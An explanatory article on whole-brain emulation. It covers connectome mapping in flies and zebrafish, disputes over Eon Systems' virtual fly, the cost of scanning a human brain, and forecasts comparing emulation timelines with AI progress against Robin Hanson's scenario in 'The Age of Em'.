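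Most wiring maps and activity recordings come from different animals, so researchers can't check whether a particular brain's wiring explains what that brain did. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus has tried to get both from a single zebrafish larva. They recorded 70,000 of its neurons while it responded to various scenes, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons reports that this took hundreds of attempts and, since 2019, more than $10 million. The team expected to finish the wiring map in 2026.

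### A claimed fly upload

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate, while an animated brain flickered beside it. A few days later its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

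Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the virtual fly combines existing models of a fly's brain and body. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified cells and 50 million connections. When the virtual leg touches sugar, the program activates taste cells in the brain model, and activity spreads through the wiring for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a few of the cells that carry commands to the body and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom". The body carries out the instruction for another 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

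The body model in Eon Systems' video already contained controllers for walking. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a real fly uses about 15,000 cells in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, to turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Eon simulated none of these cells. A short script telling the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Eon acknowledges that the visual activity in the video hardly affected the fly's behaviour, that its engineers chose some links between brain and body by hand, and that learning, hormones and states such as hunger are largely missing.

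Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed that a virtual fly's ability to walk is weak evidence that its brain model is accurate. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, her team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that almost any random network might manage this, and that Eon hadn't published enough detail to show that its model was more accurate than a random one. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed, telling The Transmitter that Eon's fly wasn't a full copy and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

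Reviewers of Brunton's paper, *The digital sphinx*, supported her challenge to Eon but found her own experiment incomplete. One asked her team to replace the worm's wiring with random or shuffled connections and see whether the fly still walked. Another pointed out that crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm. Eon's fly needs the same test. If it behaved as well with scrambled wiring, its behaviour would not be evidence that the company had copied anything important from a fly's brain.

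Better maps arrived within months. Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’* describes a June 2026 map that joins the brain to the nerve cord. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* describes a September map that covers all 166,000 cells in a male's central nervous system. People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the virtual flies whose code he could find. Most didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The creator of one fly, which hit targets in time to music, said it had overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw.

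Mineault thinks the nerve cord could greatly improve simulations, but he notes that even a complete map omits the cells' electrical properties, the delays between cells, and the exact strength of each connection. Modellers fill these gaps with guesses, values from other research, or whatever makes the model fit the recordings.

### Scanning a human brain

The same LessWrong memo that estimated an emulation's running cost also estimates the work of scanning a brain:

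**microscope-years = brain volume ÷ volume one microscope can scan in a year**

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The memo compares electron microscopy, which images extremely thin slices of tissue, with expansion microscopy, which uses a gel to swell the tissue to about 20 times its original width so that ordinary light microscopes can show its connections.

| Method | Volume per microscope each year | Microscope-years for a human brain | Approximate cost |
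|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 6 mm³ | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 1.3 mm³ | 900,000 | Not given |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 75 mm³ | 16,000 | $4 billion |

With the faster optics, 16,000 microscopes could scan a brain in a year, and preparing the tissue would take 1,000 to 2,000 workers. Some microscopes are fast enough and others produce sharp enough images, but nobody has yet built one that does both. Schons extrapolates from the expected cost of scanning a mouse brain and estimates that the first human scan would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions.

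Software then has to trace each cell through the images, and people correct its mistakes. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each cell they corrected. At that rate, correcting 86 billion cells would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million working years. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. That would still leave nearly two million working years of proofreading, so a human scan needs almost complete automation, which many specialists expect fairly soon.

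A scan also has to capture the right information the first time, because it destroys the brain. Electron microscopes show the shapes of connections but reveal little about the receptor molecules that help determine how those connections work. Expansion microscopy can label such molecules, but each extra round of staining and imaging adds time and money. If researchers later found they needed a molecule they hadn't labelled, they couldn't go back and label it. They would therefore want to scan and emulate at least one mouse before risking a person.

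### Modelling a brain that changes

An emulation needs rules for brain processes that run at different speeds. A nerve cell responds to a signal within milliseconds, and a connection can briefly strengthen or weaken with use over the next few seconds. Lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, and connections grow or disappear over days and weeks.

A neuron's fast responses are the easiest to model. A researcher can put an electrode into a cell, deliver a pulse, record the response immediately and repeat the test many times. Hodgkin-Huxley models already reproduce the firing of many real cells, and comparing models with recordings can show how much biological detail a model needs.

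Researchers can't study slow changes in the same way. To learn how a connection changes over a week, they would need to examine its molecules at the start and the end, but the methods that show such detail require dead tissue. They can watch cells in a dish for longer, though those cells may not behave as they would in a brain.

Slow changes also involve more chemistry, including switching on genes and making new proteins. Small disturbances can have large effects. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder for people to form memories even when they can still hold a conversation. By contrast, people who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The memo's inference is that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal at first but gradually develop a different personality, as a person might after years on a drug.

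One way to find the rules by which the brain's wiring changes would be to grow nerve cells, stimulate them in a known way, and preserve and examine them at a chosen moment. Each cell would provide only one measurement, after one to three months of growth. The memo's estimate is about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need. But they might have to do most of this work only once, since people probably differ much more in their wiring than in these rules.

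Without those rules, engineers could run an emulated accountant only with fixed connections. She could keep a client's question in mind while the brain activity holding it lasted, but she would form no lasting memory of the client. She would resemble Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. He could talk intelligently but soon forgot the conversation. Unlike her, he could still learn new manual skills with practice.

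Notes would help the accountant less than they help a language model, because she would have to reread them at roughly human speed whenever she lost track.

### Two sets of forecasts

Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Either could also cost ten times as much.

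His late-2040s date is for emulating a generic human brain. He expects researchers to combine data from many people, so the first emulation won't have any one person's memories and personality. The employers in Hanson's scenario want to copy a particular engineer or lawyer for what she has learned, and that would take further progress.

AI forecasts differ more widely. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects rapid progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, seven doublings from METR's figure of 16 hours in May 2026 would bring it to about 2,000 hours, a full working year, around the end of 2028. But a year of office work includes a lot that METR's tests leave out.

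The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

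| Forecast from 2026 | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Schons | Fly or fish emulation | 2029–2034 |
| Eon Systems' plan | Mouse emulation | 2028 |
| Schons | Mouse emulation | 2030s, or up to ten years later |
| Schons | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later |
| The LessWrong memo | AGI | Probably 2031–2036 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Institute's experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

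The experts' dates for human emulation and AGI are almost the same. But their definition of AGI requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and machines could take most mental work long before they met that standard in the last few. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. Machines therefore have a good chance of taking most of the work before emulations arrive, even if AGI as the institute defines it arrives around 2050.

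### Emulations first

Emulations would be more likely to arrive first if AI progress nearly stopped while neuroscience continued, or if spending on emulation grew much larger. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and the memo puts annual funding in the low tens of millions of dollars. A billion dollars would equal decades of current spending, but it couldn't make nerve cells grow faster or remove the need to test each step on animals.

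Governments could also halt AI development long enough for emulation to catch up. The memo gives only about a 1% chance that both governments agree to such a halt and emulations turn out to be useful for making AI safe.

Hanson's argument would apply well in this situation. Employers would copy skilled people into jobs that still suited human minds, and chip companies would gain customers who wanted hardware designed for brain emulation. If computing costs, including memory, halved every three years, an hour of an emulation's thought would cost about $50 by 2048, which might be affordable for much ordinary professional work.

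Emulations' lead over AI might not last, because employers could also copy the best AI researchers. If AI had stalled for lack of good ideas, thousands of those copies might find some. If a government had halted AI research, the copies would make a secret project easier to staff.

### Machines first

Machines are likely to take jobs gradually, so the amount of work left for emulations depends on the pace as well as the order. Suppose machines take over half of the remaining human mental work in every fixed period. When emulations arrive, the share of today's human work still in human hands will be:

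**0.5^(years until emulations ÷ years for machines to take half)**

The table uses Schons's central date and the two ends of his error range, counted from 2026. The paces are invented.

| Emulations arrive in | Machines take half every 5 years | Every 10 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 5% | 22% | 47% |
| 2068 | 0.3% | 5% | 23% |
| 2098 | Under 0.01% | 0.7% | 8% |

If machines take half of the remaining work every 20 years, it may not matter much if emulations arrive late. At the fastest pace, little work would be left even if emulations arrived on Schons's central date. Some of the remaining jobs would be tasks that machines still did badly, where an emulation might be useful. In others, the law or the customer would insist on a human, and an emulation might not count as one.

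Emulations could still take jobs back from machines, as Hanson predicts, if they did the jobs more cheaply. But in firms that had reorganised around machines, connecting an emulation to the rest of the work would add to its cost.

Hanson could reply that the few jobs machines still can't do may be worth a lot. When machines do everything else cheaply, those jobs can limit total output and pay well. This is possible, but high pay would also give AI companies more reason to automate those jobs, which wouldn't require scanning anyone's brain.

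### Machines that build emulations

AI might also do the research that makes emulation possible. The memo estimates that even if AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take at least about a year. Six months would be possible only if nearly everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment.

The memo assumes that advanced AI could design the experiments and trace the cells almost without human help, but several physical steps would remain. Preparing brain tissue chemically takes at least several weeks. Nerve cells need months to mature before anyone can measure how they learn. Those results have to come before tests on mice, and the mouse tests have to succeed before a human scan. But four times as many microscopes could finish a year's scanning in three months.

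Checking long-term learning would be slow too. Researchers would have to observe a real mouse for six months to find out whether an emulated one changes in the same way over that time. If the two differ, they may have to correct the rules and begin again. A careful team might also test an emulated monkey before emulating a person.

According to the memo, advanced AI probably could not avoid all this by scanning a living brain. Brain tissue scatters light, so optical microscopes cannot produce sharp images deep inside it, and MRI signals become too weak when the imaged volumes are very small. A scanner would have to get petabytes of data out of the skull without damaging the tissue, which no known method comes close to doing.

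Schons is more doubtful about how much AI will speed up emulation. He describes dozens of interdependent steps, and laboratory skills that take years to learn. His argument is strongest for AI that only assists human scientists. In the memo's scenario, AI can manage the whole project and direct robots, but robots still lack much of the manual skill that laboratory work needs. So a year seems closer to a minimum than a likely figure.

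Even a one-year delay would weaken the case for emulated workers. An AI able to work out how brains learn could probably also prepare a tax return or negotiate with a supplier. Firms take time to reorganise, so living people might still hold many jobs when the first emulation ran. But an employer who wanted to replace them could already use the AI that had helped build the emulation, at a much lower running cost. People might then want emulations mainly to outlive their bodies, or because they valued a particular person's company or judgement.

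### Hanson's 80% estimate

Hanson estimated, probably in 2018, an 80% chance that *The Age of Em* would prove a useful guide to the future, partly because he thought no single team would suddenly invent AGI. In the book, he had given at least a 30% chance of this if his main assumptions held.

He stated the claim in a form that people could bet on. The bet is that, within some number of doublings of the world economy after emulations become as cheap as the median human worker, more than some share of world income will for a time pay for emulations' work, and that the book will be a useful guide during that time. He left both numbers open, so bettors would have had to agree on them first.

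The claim sets no date for the first emulation and counts time only from when emulations match human wages, so nothing that has happened since 2018 could have settled it. Hanson thought his scenario would still be relevant if emulations earned 10% of world income, which can serve as a rough threshold. In three of the nine cases in the table above, people would still be doing more than 10% of today's human mental work when emulations arrived. Emulations could come close to the threshold in those cases by taking over only the work people still did, but in the other six they would have to take a lot of work back from machines.

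Since 2018, researchers have finished several maps of the fly's nervous system, but they still can't emulate a worm. Over the same period, AI systems have gone from writing a few plausible paragraphs to doing most of the programming at some companies. Hanson's 80% estimate was high even when machines couldn't seriously compete with people for most office work, and emulations now look much less likely to arrive first.
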